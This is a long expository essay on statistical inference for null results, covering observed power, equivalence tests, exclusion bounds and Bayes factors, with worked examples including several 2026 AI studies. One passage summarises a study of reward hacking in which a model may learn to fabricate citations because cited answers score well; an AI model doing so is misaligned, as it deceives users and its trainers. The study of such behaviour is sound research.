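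Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found that articles in 19 applied journals recommended calculating power after the experiment, and that at least two journals asked authors for these calculations. The practice sounds sensible because if a study with high power found nothing, there is probably no effect, whereas a study with low power could easily have missed one.

Observed power can't support this reasoning. Replacing δ with the estimate turns δ/SE into the z-value:

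observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

Observed power and the p-value both depend only on z, so observed power is the p-value on a different scale. When p is 0.05, observed power is almost exactly 50%, and it falls as p rises, so a non-significant z-test cannot have high observed power.

In series A, observed power falls from 40% at 50 questions to 20% at 200, then to 9% at both 800 and 3,200. Over the same range, the power to detect a 5-point effect rises from 11% to nearly 100%. Someone who took high observed power as support for the null hypothesis would find the most support after the first 50 questions, when the upper end of the interval was +25.9, and much less after all 3,200, when it was +2.2.

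Of two non-significant results, the one nearer to significance has the higher observed power. Judged by observed power, it supports the null hypothesis better, but its smaller p-value is stronger evidence against the null. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

A related mistake is to calculate how many more questions would have made the result significant. With an estimate of +4 after 200 questions, the researcher could work out that about 1,225 questions would have given 80% power, and blame the small sample. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that this calculation always gives a larger sample size, even if the null hypothesis is true, because it assumes the estimate is right. In series A, the estimate had dropped to 1 by 800 questions.

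Researchers also use observed power to support significant results. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* (2019) discusses a heart disease trial that estimated a hazard ratio of 0.69 (a 31% lower rate of events), with a p-value of 0.03. The investigators cited an observed power of 89.7% as a sign that the result was reliable. By the formula above, a p-value of 0.03 corresponds to an observed power of only about 58%, so their figure must come from some other calculation. The commentary recommends looking instead at the interval for the hazard ratio, which ran from 0.49 to 0.96. The treatment might have reduced the rate of events by as little as 4% or as much as 51%.

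### Why a detectable effect is not an upper limit

Hoenig and Heisey also object to power calculations that don't use the observed effect. For example, after a non-significant result, a researcher might work out which effects the study had high power to detect and conclude that the true effect must be smaller, since otherwise the study would have found it.

Their counterexample is a study with a sample mean of 2 and an SE of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, which requires a mean above 2.01. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data don't rule out a true mean of 4, even though the study would have had 97% power to detect it.

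This is a close call, because 4 is so near the end of the interval that a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject it. The mistake is more serious at the conventional 80% power, where the minimum detectable effect is 2.9. A researcher who treated 2.9 as an upper limit would wrongly rule out effects from 2.9 to 4.0.

The minimum detectable effect depends only on the standard error, whereas a confidence interval also depends on the estimate. In the invented experiment with 800 questions, the minimum detectable effect is 5 points whatever the result, but the upper end of the interval is 3.5 points if the estimate is zero and 6.9 points if the estimate just misses significance.

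Suppose the researcher nevertheless calls an effect negligible if the result is non-significant and the study had at least 80% power to detect 5 points. An estimate of +3.4 from 800 questions counts as negligible, although its interval reaches 6.9. An estimate of +2 from 3,200 questions does not, because it is significant, even though its interval (0.3 to 3.7) lies entirely below 5. Hoenig and Heisey object that under such a rule, more precise data make it harder to conclude that an effect is negligible, when they should make it easier.

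Hoenig and Heisey are less convincing when they claim that the power approach paradox also applies to detectable effects. Suppose two hypothetical studies both find +3 points, one with 200 questions (p = 0.40) and one with 800 (p = 0.09). The larger study has the smaller minimum detectable effect, so on this approach it gives stronger support to the null hypothesis, even though its result is closer to significance. Hoenig and Heisey call this kind of conclusion nonsensical. But the larger study's interval is −0.5 to 6.5, while the smaller one's is −3.9 to 9.9. The larger study is therefore better evidence against an effect of 8 points as well as against an effect of exactly zero, and the conclusion is absurd only if "the null" means exactly zero.

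Power describes how well a study design would detect a true effect of a given size, and it does not depend on the estimate the study produced. The interval around that estimate shows which effects the data exclude.

### Power across many studies

In Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack accepts that observed power adds no information beyond the p-value of a single test. He objects to people citing Hoenig and Heisey's 2001 paper against every power calculation based on observed effects, including those that combine many studies. Similarly, one person's height is a poor estimate of a population's average height, but we can still estimate that average from many people's heights.

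Schimmack imagines a researcher who plans four studies with 128 participants each, enough for 80% power if the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations. All four give non-significant results, with estimates of 0, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. If the true effect were the average of these, 0.15, each study would have had only 13% power, and there would have been a 57% chance of all four missing it. The researcher learns that the original plan was far too optimistic, and can either give up or plan larger studies.

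That is a reasonable use of the data, but the pooled estimate alone is enough to exclude the planned effect of 0.5. Its SE is about 0.09 (the post gives 0.044, half of what a two-group design with 512 participants implies), so the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32. The 13% is also very uncertain, since each study's power would be 5% if the effect were zero and about 45% if it were 0.32.

Averaging observed power across studies, instead of averaging their effect estimates, biases the result. If every study has 80% power, observed power averages about 72%. If there is no effect, it averages 17%, although the chance of a significant result is only 5%. Selective publication would raise the average further.

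Schimmack also recommends observed power for detecting publication bias. If a set of studies had low power but nearly all of them report significant results, some non-significant results are probably missing. Hoenig and Heisey's argument does not rule out this use, because it concerns how a set of results came to be published. Observed power still does not help interpret a single non-significant result.

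### Three studies from 2026

Some applications give language models a persistent memory of notes about the user, which different models may read. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested whether rewriting ambiguous notes before storing them makes models agree more about what the notes mean. They had three models answer questions using 172 invented notes and scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.730 with the original notes and 0.739 with the rewritten ones, a difference of 0.009 (p = 0.46). At several earlier points in the study, with between 14 and 108 notes, the improvement in agreement had looked like the more consistent of the two effects they were testing.

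They calculated a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033, three to four times the effect they observed, and estimated that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many notes. They concluded that the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect. Alternatively, they suggested, models may disagree mainly because they were trained differently, in which case rewriting the notes would do little.

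Their caution is right, but the power calculation adds little to it. The minimum detectable effect divided by the observed effect is 2.8/z, so both the "three to four times" and the larger sample size follow from the p-value. Every non-significant result has a minimum detectable effect at least 1.4 times its estimate.

The interval, −0.014 to 0.033, is more useful. Its upper end matches the minimum detectable effect only by coincidence. If a gain in agreement of less than 0.05 would not justify rewriting, this study has already found that the gain is too small. If a gain of 0.02 would be worth having, the question is still open. Vadnere and Lonarkar's calculation can't distinguish these cases because it started from the observed effect instead of a smallest effect of interest.

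In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) fixed the effect size in advance. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on what the proxy stands for. A model might learn to invent citations because answers with citations look well supported. Naboulsi tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, on 900 questions, and preregistered the prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply during training for questions whose real sources are obscure.

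Naboulsi planned to test 23 checkpoints, which would have given 97.5% power to detect the predicted effect, but tested only 12. Fabrication rose sharply overall, but for obscure sources the odds rose by an extra factor of 1.09 per stage, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.21. Naboulsi then simulated the smaller design with the preregistered effect size and found 73% power, or 54% at the strictest threshold the correction for multiple tests could impose. Naboulsi calls the null result "uninformative" and does not calculate power at the observed estimate because that would be circular.

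"Uninformative" is a little strong, because a non-significant result is still weak evidence against the predicted effect. With 73% power, that result is about 3.5 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect, or about twice as likely at the strict threshold.

Naboulsi then added three of the missing checkpoints, following a rule based on power and not on the effect estimate. The extension gave the study a second chance at a false positive, but the new result was also null. Power rose from 73% to 83% (69% at the strict threshold), and the estimate became 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. As Naboulsi says, the interval is more useful here than the power, because it is compatible with an extra rise of only one or two percent in the odds per stage. The increase in power would not by itself make an uninformative null informative, but the upper end of the interval also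 fell from 1.21 to 1.01.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) reports what the study could detect separately from what its data exclude. The study examined borderline submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to test whether the people making the final decisions hold some groups of authors to a higher standard. If they do, the papers they accept from those groups should later do better than other accepted papers with the same review scores, for example by attracting more citations.

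In simulations, the minimum detectable difference was about 0.15 standard deviations for each of three comparisons (institutional prestige, country and gender), but the results support different conclusions. For authors from less prestigious institutions, the one-sided 95% limit on the citation difference was −0.06, which excludes any citation advantage. For authors from countries that the study does not class as Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the limit was +0.06, and the estimate of +0.045 was statistically significant even though it was far below the minimum detectable difference.

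The paper gives these limits in standard deviations, but they are probably in percentile ranks, the scale of its citation measure. With roughly 4,700 papers, an outcome with a standard deviation of 1 should produce an SE of about 0.03, but the reported SE is 0.008. If the limits are in percentile ranks, 0.06 is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the data on country exclude less than the paper claims, and the limit is above the minimum detectable difference instead of well below it.

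The method used to calculate standard errors failed for gender and gave no usable interval. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore call the gender comparison inconclusive, although in theory the design was as sensitive to gender differences as to the others.

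## Equivalence tests: showing that an effect is too small to matter

If an interval contains only effects too small to matter, the true effect is probably too small to matter. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning and has a known error rate. Pharmacologists developed such tests to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Donald Schuirmann set out in 1987.

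### How the two tests work

The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that there is no effect. A researcher who uses this test to show that there is no effect therefore starts by assuming the desired conclusion, and imprecise data make that assumption harder to reject, as Fitzgerald (2024) points out in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*. TOST reverses the burden of proof, because its null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher has to reject it.

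This requires a margin, Δ, which is the smallest effect of interest (5 points in the invented experiment). An effect could be large enough to matter in either direction, so there are two null hypotheses:

- The true effect is −5 points or lower.
- The true effect is +5 points or higher.

Each has its own test statistic:

z_lower = (estimate + Δ) / SE

z_upper = (estimate − Δ) / SE

These are ordinary z-values, except that they measure the estimate's distance from a margin instead of from zero. The researcher rejects the lower hypothesis if z_lower is above 1.645 and the upper one if z_upper is below −1.645, the cutoffs for one-sided tests at the 5% level. The researcher must reject both hypotheses to conclude equivalence, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

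Each test can use a 5% threshold, although running two tests often calls for a stricter one. The true effect can't be both below −5 and above +5, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. To claim equivalence wrongly, the researcher would have to reject that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval, which runs 1.645 SEs to either side of the estimate, lies entirely inside the margin, so checking that interval is enough. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. The difference test still uses the 95% interval, and using the wrong one can change the result. After 50 questions, for example, the 90% interval excludes zero but the 95% interval does not.

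| Questions (n) | Series A: 90% interval | Series A: equivalence p | Series B: 90% interval | Series B: equivalence p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.4 to +23.6 | 0.84 | +0.4 to +23.6 | 0.84 |
| 200 | −1.8 to +9.8 | 0.39 | −0.8 to +10.8 | 0.50 |
| 800 | −1.9 to +3.9 | 0.012 | +1.1 to +6.9 | 0.29 |
| 3,200 | −1.0 to +2.0 | below 0.001 | +2.5 to +5.5 | 0.13 |

At 200 questions, series A rules out an effect of −5 points (z_lower is 2.55) but not +5 (z_upper is −0.28). At 800 questions, z_lower is 3.39 and z_upper is −2.26, so series A passes the test. The data now exclude effects of 5 points or more in either direction, but they don't show that the prompt has no effect. Series B never passes, even though its estimate is below 5 from 800 questions onward.

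Understated standard errors and repeated looks at the data undermine equivalence tests too. If the true effect is exactly 5 points, a researcher who tests for equivalence at both 800 and 3,200 questions will wrongly claim equivalence in about 9% of studies.

### Combining the equivalence test with a difference test

Each test can be significant or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Equivalence test significant | Equivalence test not significant |
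|---|---|---|
| Difference test not significant | Negligible, and perhaps zero (series A at 800) | Inconclusive (series A at 200) |
| Difference test significant | Real but negligible | Real, and perhaps large enough to matter (series B at 3,200) |

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a hypothetical study whose result changes from inconclusive to real but negligible as its sample grows. Researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes and want to check that this doesn't also change their mood. They regard a change of less than half a scale point as too small to matter. With 15 people per group, mood differs by 0.32 points, and neither the test against zero nor the test against the half-point margin is significant. With 200 per group and the same difference, both are significant (p = 0.003 and p = 0.048, respectively). Series B would reach this outcome at about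 6,800 questions if its estimate stayed at 4.

This outcome becomes more common as studies grow. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) calculates what share of significant results are negligible when true effects vary from study to study. In one example, the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and effects within 0.2 of zero count as negligible. At a sample size of about 37, about 15% of the significant results are negligible. With very large samples, the share is nearly 50%, because almost every effect is then significant, including the negligible ones.

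Some researchers test for equivalence only after a difference test has come out non-significant, a procedure called conditional equivalence testing. Campbell and Lakens use it in a comparison of methods in *Can we disregard the whole model?* but do not recommend it. Fitzgerald objects that anyone who follows it strictly will report a real but negligible effect simply as an effect, because they skip the equivalence test once the difference test is significant.

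With enough data, a result can no longer be non-significant on both tests. In the invented experiment this happens at about 1,300 questions, when 1.96 SEs and 1.645 SEs together add up to less than the margin. Campbell and Lakens give a similar figure for a regression with five predictors, where the question is whether they jointly explain at least 10% of the variation in an outcome. Above 184 observations, an inconclusive result is impossible. (With Bayes factors, it is possible at any sample size.)

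Series B is conclusive in this sense at 3,200 questions, but the researcher still can't tell from it whether to adopt the prompt. In a minimum effect test, an effect is shown to be large enough to matter only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin. With 3,200 questions, an estimate of +6.5 would fail because its interval starts at 4.8, while an estimate of +7 would pass. Fitzgerald recommends combining this test with TOST and calling a result inconclusive if it passes neither test, even if it differs significantly from zero.

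### How many questions equivalence takes

Suppose the true effect is zero. The test passes if the estimate is within Δ − 1.645 SE of zero. For 80% power, 80% of estimates have to fall in that range, with 10% too high and 10% too low. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 SEs above the mean, so

Δ − 1.645 SE = 1.28 SE

and therefore Δ = 2.93 SE. Substituting SD / √n for the SE gives

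n = (2.93 × SD / Δ)²

With an SD of 50 and a margin of 5, or a tenth of an SD, this comes to about 860 questions. That agrees with Lakens (2017), who lists 1,713 people per group for that margin in *Equivalence Tests* and says that paired designs need half that number of pairs, or about 857.

Showing that a 5-point effect is absent takes only slightly more data than the 784 questions needed to detect one. With 800 questions, the power to show equivalence is 76% if there is no effect. A study with 200 questions can't show equivalence, because its 90% interval extends 5.8 points on either side of the estimate and won't fit inside a 5-point margin even if the estimate is exactly zero. The same is true of any study with 270 questions or fewer.

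If only one direction matters, the study can be smaller. A researcher who would also discard a prompt that reduces mentions needs only the upper test, which takes about 620 questions.

These figures assume a true effect of exactly zero, which is optimistic. The closer the true effect is to the margin, the more questions the two-sided test needs:

| True effect | Questions for 80% power to show equivalence |
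|---|---|
| 0 | 860 |
| 1 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 3,860 |
| 4 | 15,500 |

At 5 points the number is infinite, or rather, the test should not pass at all.

### When no method can resolve a margin

Hait shows that there is a limit to how well any test can perform near the margin, and that this limit depends on the ratio of the margin to the standard error.

A method for telling effects of at most 4 points from effects of at least 6 can make two mistakes. It can call a negligible effect meaningful or a meaningful one negligible. Effects between 4 and 6 points are left out because they are too close to the margin to classify. Always answering "negligible", whatever the data, gives error rates of 0% and 100%, which add up to 100%. Hait's formula implies that in the invented experiment, no method can get the worst-case sum below 78% with 200 questions, 57% with 800 or 26% with 3,200. Getting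 it down to 10% would take about 6,800 questions.

With a fixed margin, the error rates approach zero as the sample grows. But researchers sometimes narrow their margins as their measurements improve. If the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, it stays the same number of standard errors wide, so the error rates never approach zero. If it shrinks faster, every method ends up no better than ignoring the data. An effect can then be many times larger than the margin and still be undetectable.

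Hait's results also treat the margin as given in advance, and they don't help anyone choose it.

### Justifying the margin

People can reasonably dispute the premise that effects inside an equivalence test's margin don't matter. Someone who thinks a 3-point gain is worth having can accept every number in the table of intervals and still deny that series A showed a negligible effect at 800 questions, because the interval reached +3.9. At 3,200 questions the interval reached only +2.0, so they would have to agree that the effect was negligible.

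*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes several ways to justify a margin. One is to derive it from a theory. Burriss and colleagues tested the idea that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of the menstrual cycle as a signal to men. Such a signal works only if men can see it, so a natural margin is the smallest difference in redness that the eye can detect. The 22 women's faces did redden, but too little for men to notice.

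Another way to set the margin is to ask people which changes they notice. Button and colleagues compared patients' scores on a depression questionnaire with whether the patients said they felt better, and estimated that the smallest improvement that matters is a 17.5% reduction in the score. For a choice between two prompts, the margin might be based on expenses, such as the extra computing a longer prompt requires.

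The chapter also recommends setting margins in raw units such as percentage points. A margin in standard deviations depends on the sample's standard deviation, which slightly biases the test.

Researchers often base a replication's margin on the original study. In one example from Lakens, an experiment with 21 people per group found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. Moery and Calin-Jageman repeated it with 184 people, and the group averages were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. Following a published recommendation, they set the margin at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which was 0.38 points. The equivalence test passed (p = 0.004). This is good evidence that the original study was too small to have detected whatever effect there is. It doesn't show that a 0.3-point shift in moral judgment is unimportant, and the margin would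 have been wider if the original study had been smaller.

#### Margins chosen after the data

A researcher who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. Series A passes at 200 questions with a margin of 10 points, and series B passes at 3,200 with a margin of 6. The 5% error rate means little if the researcher would have chosen a different margin for different data.

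Fitzgerald calls this "ROPE-hacking" and cites strong evidence that it happens in medical research. ROPE stands for "region of practical equivalence", another name for the range inside the margin. Preregistration doesn't fully prevent it, since a researcher who wants a null result can preregister an excessively wide margin. Fitzgerald proposes asking independent experts or the people affected for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and setting the margin at the median answer. This takes the choice away from the person with an interest in the result, though experts can also be wrong about what matters.

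#### Margins widened for small samples

When there are no theoretical or practical grounds for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the study's minimum detectable effect. He wanted to get psychologists started with equivalence tests, since few had ever specified a smallest effect of interest.

The problem with this margin is that it widens as the sample shrinks, from 2.5 points for 3,200 questions to 20 points for 50. If the true effect is zero, a study passes the equivalence test about 75% of the time, whatever its sample size. Even with a true effect of 5 points, a 50-question study would pass 64% of the time. Series A would pass at 200 questions, where the margin is 9.9 points and the interval ends at 9.8.

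The claim "we can exclude effects of 20 points or more" is still valid. But readers tend to remember that the study showed equivalence and forget the 20-point margin, and a margin based on the researcher's budget gives no information about which effects matter.

### Exclusion bounds

A researcher without a defensible margin can instead report the narrowest margin the data would have passed. This is the exclusion bound:

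exclusion bound = |estimate| + 1.645 SE

In series A, the bound falls from 23.6 points at 50 questions to 9.8, 3.9 and 2.0. In series B, it ends at 5.5. Although the bound is computed from the data, it is valid as a confidence limit because the true effect is smaller than the bound in at least 95% of studies. Whether an effect of that size would matter is a separate judgment.

#### Can models report changes to their own computation?

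Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can detect changes to their internal activity. The experiment altered a model's activations while it worked on a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Sham runs included the same follow-up question but no alteration. The outcome was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

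Over 11,216 pairs of runs, AUROC was about 50.07%. The test ruled out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and of more than 0.15 points at a far stricter level (p below 0.0001). The 95% interval for a related measure, d′, excluded zero, so taken at face value the effect is real but negligible. Ferrara had not fixed a margin in advance, and argues that an advantage of a tenth of a point would put one extra case in a thousand in the right order, which no monitoring system could use. The lack of a preset margin hardly matters here, because the bound is far below any plausible one.

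A more important limitation is that the 11,216 pairs come from only two of the eight models. The battery that covers all eight has 508 usable pairs, and some of its estimates for single models are large. One of these, Mistral-7B's d′ (which is zero at chance), fell from 0.54 after 68 pairs to 0.37 after 74, and was 0.02 over 3,646 pairs in the larger battery. The other six models have no comparable data, so the very tight bound does not extend to them.

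The bound also covers only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs in which the model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as no evidence of detection would have moved the pooled d′ from +0.004 to −0.122. That shift probably corresponds to two or three points of AUROC, well outside the 0.15-point bound. It is in the wrong direction to suggest introspection, but it means the real uncertainty is much larger than a tenth of a point.

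An insensitive test could also have produced the null result. Ferrara checked this by training one model to report such alterations. That model then correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

#### Do new judges score differently because they know more?

Many research pipelines use a language model as a judge to score texts and replace it when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. To test whether the versions disagreed because one knew more than the other, they gave both the same packet of facts. This narrowed the gap between their scores by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to +0.158). The exclusion bound was 0.143, meaning that an equivalence test can rule out effects larger than that.

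They describe the margins as exclusion bounds, "not equivalence declarations in the strict Lakens sense", because the margins came from the data and not from a smallest effect of interest. Without the facts, the gaps between versions were 0.32 and 0.26 standard deviations in the two model families they tested. The data therefore show that the facts don't close the whole gap, but the facts could still be closing almost half of it.

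Zhang and Yang also gave the judges short lists of defects based on human reviews. In an exploratory analysis, real lists narrowed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than mismatched ones did, a significant difference. A replication with a third model family and 33 proposals estimated this difference at −0.082, with an interval from −0.493 to +0.329. Zhang and Yang call this a failed replication in the main text, but in an appendix they say it should count as inconclusive because the exclusion bound, 0.427, is wider than any defensible margin. The appendix is right, since the replication's interval includes the original 0.214.

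### Testing published null claims in economics

Fitzgerald used equivalence tests to check published claims of "no effect", starting with 279 claims from the abstracts of articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. More than 72% of them were flat statements that there was no effect, with no mention of statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. Fitzgerald could reproduce and standardize the estimates behind 135 of the claims, a total of 876 estimates from 81 articles.

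Fitzgerald then ran two equivalence tests on each estimate, using deliberately generous margins. The first margin was 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, and the second was a partial correlation of 0.1. More than a quarter of published effects in economics are smaller than the second margin. For the average claim, between 36.1% and 38.5% of the supporting estimates failed the first test and between 60.9% and 63.3% failed the second, depending on how claims and articles were weighted.

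These rates depend on the margin, so Fitzgerald also calculated how wide it would have to be for researchers to find the failure rate acceptable. In a survey of 62 researchers, the median respondent would tolerate a failure rate of about 13% for the correlation test. Reaching that rate would require a margin of 0.317, which would treat nearly three-quarters of published effects in economics as practically zero. The respondents' median prediction of the failure rate for the first test was 35.1%, almost exactly right, but they underestimated the rate for the second.

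The failures came mostly from imprecise estimates and less from large ones. Almost a third of the 876 estimates had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

The tests show that, for a large share of the estimates, the data could not support the claim in the abstract, which should have called the result inconclusive. The failure rates don't establish Fitzgerald's further conclusion that many of these null claims are probably false negatives. An imprecise estimate fails an equivalence test even if the true effect is exactly zero, as series A did at 200 questions, so the same failure rates could occur in a field where every null claim was correct. The margins are also general benchmarks, which Fitzgerald agrees are not suitable for judging any single question.

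## Bayesian support for the null

An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than some margin, but not that it is exactly zero. A Bayes factor can support an exact zero, though only in comparison with a stated alternative. BF01 is the probability of the data under the null hypothesis divided by their probability under the alternative. A BF01 of 5 means the data are five times as probable under the null as under the alternative, and a BF01 of 0.2 means the reverse.

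The strength of the evidence against the null depends heavily on the choice of alternative. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads five times in a row, which gives a p-value of 0.031 for a fair coin. The run is 32 times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, but only 1.17 times as likely if the tosser has a slight bias toward heads.

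A Bayes factor is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. It is the amount by which the data should change someone's odds:

odds on the null after the data = odds before the data × BF01

With even prior odds, a BF01 of 5 gives posterior odds of 5 to 1 in favor of the null, or a probability of 83%. But someone who agrees with Tukey that no effect is ever exactly zero gives the null a prior probability of zero, and no Bayes factor can raise it.

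### Deriving the Bayes factor

If the true effect is zero, the estimate varies around zero with a standard deviation equal to its SE. To calculate a Bayes factor, the researcher also has to specify which effects to expect if the null hypothesis is false. A common choice for this prior is a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation τ. With τ = 10 points, the prior gives a 68% probability to effects within 10 points of zero and 5% to effects more than 20 points from zero.

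Under the alternative, the estimate is a true effect drawn from this prior plus sampling error. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the estimate follows a normal distribution around zero with variance τ² + SE². BF01 is the height of the first curve at the observed estimate divided by the height of the second, which simplifies to

BF01 = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²))

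In series A at 800 questions, for example, the estimate is +1 and the SE is 1.8. At +1, the null curve is 0.192 high and the alternative curve, which is almost six times as wide, is 0.039 high, a ratio of 4.9.

The square root in the formula is the ratio of the two curves' widths. The exponential term equals 1 when the estimate is zero and falls as z moves away from zero, so the square root is the maximum support for the null hypothesis at a given sample size.

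| Questions (n) | Largest possible BF01 | Series A: BF01 | Series B: BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.48 |
| 3,200 | 11.4 | 9.7 | about 1/2,300 |

Researchers often treat Bayes factors of 3 and 10 as the thresholds for moderate and strong evidence. After 3,200 questions, series A falls just short of strong evidence for a zero effect, while the evidence against zero in series B is overwhelming. At 800 questions, the significant result in series B (p = 0.02) amounts to odds of only about 2 to 1 against the null hypothesis. Significant results are often this weak. Aust and colleagues report that, with a normal prior, a p-value of 0.05 provides evidence of at most 2.1 to 1 against the null.

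### Why support for a true null grows slowly

When the true effect is zero, z does not grow with the sample, so the exponential term stays about the same and BF01 grows with the square root of n. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore only doubles BF01. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, reaching a BF01 of 10 would take about 2,500 questions, and reaching 100 would take about 250,000.

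When the effect is real, z² in the exponent grows in proportion to n. With a 4-point effect, the exponential term becomes ten times smaller with about every 720 additional questions. If both series continued to 12,800 questions, with z still at 0.57 in series A and the estimate still at 4 points in series B, BF01 would be about 19 in series A and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ in series B.

The growth is uneven because the alternative includes effects very close to zero. At 3,200 questions, a true effect of 0.2 points predicts almost the same data as an effect of zero, so no realistic result could strongly favor zero over 0.2. An estimate near zero is evidence against the larger effects in the alternative, but not against the tiny ones. But an estimate many SEs from zero is very unlikely under the null hypothesis.

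*Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) concludes that, for this reason, many standard Bayesian methods are only marginally better than significance tests at summarizing evidence for a true null. One solution is a prior that gives no weight to an effect of zero and very little to effects near it. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) discusses several such priors, including the normal-moment prior, which multiplies a normal curve by the square of the effect and so has two humps, one on each side of zero. With this prior, support for a true null grows with n to the power 1.5, so four times as many questions give eight times the support.

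If the humps are at −10 and +10 points, BF01 in series A is 46 at 800 questions and 340 at 3,200. BF01 improves this much because the researcher has changed the question. The alternative is now that the effect is probably around 10 points in either direction, which is much easier to rule out. A real effect of 4 points fits neither hypothesis well, and series B at 800 questions gives a BF01 of 1.1, compared with 0.48 under the normal prior.

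### How much depends on the prior

The weakest premise is the value of τ. A researcher who thinks that prompt changes usually have small effects might choose 3 points, and one who has no idea how large the effects are might choose 30.

| τ | Series A, n = 800 | Series A, n = 3,200 | Series B, n = 800 | Series B, n = 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 1/3,500 |
| 10 points | 4.9 | 9.7 | 0.48 | 1/2,300 |
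| 30 points | 14 | 29 | 1.3 | 1/820 |

The data are the same within each column. At 800 questions, series A is either barely informative or strong evidence of no effect, depending on what the researcher expected beforehand.

A wide prior favors the null hypothesis because it puts most of its probability on large effects, which the data rule out. With τ = 30, 87% of the probability under the alternative is on effects beyond 5 points, which leaves 13% for the small effects that would fit the data. With τ = 3, only 10% is on effects beyond 5 points, so the two hypotheses make similar predictions and it takes a lot of data to tell them apart.

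Some conclusions hold under different priors. Whenever the estimate is less than one SE from zero, BF01 is above 1 for every value of τ, so both later rows of series A give at least slight evidence for zero. In series B at 3,200 questions, any sensible τ gives overwhelming evidence against zero. But the strength of support for a null hypothesis always depends on the prior, so "BF01 = 10" is hard to interpret without it.

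#### Default priors

Many researchers use a default prior, which saves them from defending a choice. One popular default is the unit-information prior, which contains about as much information as a single observation. In the invented experiment, this means τ = 50 points, which implies an implausibly high one-in-three chance that a new prompt would shift the rate of mentions by more than 50 points.

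Aust and colleagues show that under this prior BF01 is roughly 3 × p × √n when p is below 0.10. The approximation goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in the 1930s. Across 704 published t-tests, it was within a factor of 3 of a commonly used default Bayes factor except in very small samples. It is a handy check on how impressive a p-value is, but it assumes the width of this prior. For series B at 800 questions it gives 2.0, so the data would slightly favor no effect even though the result is significant and the estimate is 4 points. Aust and colleagues accept narrower priors when there is strong background knowledge.

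*Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (Gronau, Raj K. N. and Wagenmakers, 2019) describes an imaginary firm that gives resilience training to half of 1,000 new employees. After six months, 269 of the 500 trained employees are still in the job, compared with 249 of the 500 others. The paper's software uses a default normal prior on the log odds ratio with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a change in retention of more than 20 percentage points. The formula above then gives a BF01 of about 3.6, or moderate evidence that the training does nothing. This could mislead the firm, because the estimated gain is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +10, and many firms would pay for a gain of 4 points. If the firm expected effects of around 5 points and set the standard deviation to 0.2, BF01 would be about 1.1. The data would then barely favor either hypothesis, which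 seems a better description of them.

Gronau and colleagues warn that large changes in the prior can change the result a lot, and their software lets users base the prior on what they expect. Datta and colleagues suggest reporting the Bayes factor for a range of priors, so that readers can look up the effect size they had in mind. In their example, 100 observations give a z-value of 1. With two-humped priors, support for the null hypothesis is "positive" if the humps are more than 0.12 standard deviations from zero, and "strong" if they are more than about a third of a standard deviation away.

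Patra and Jha point out that the prior also affects whether Bayes factors keep false alarms rare when researchers analyze the data repeatedly as they collect it.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

For a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor shifts toward the null hypothesis as the sample grows. Suppose p is exactly 0.05 in each of the following studies and τ is 10 points.

| Questions (n) | Estimate | BF01 |
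|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| 3,200 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80,000 | 0.35 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 29 |

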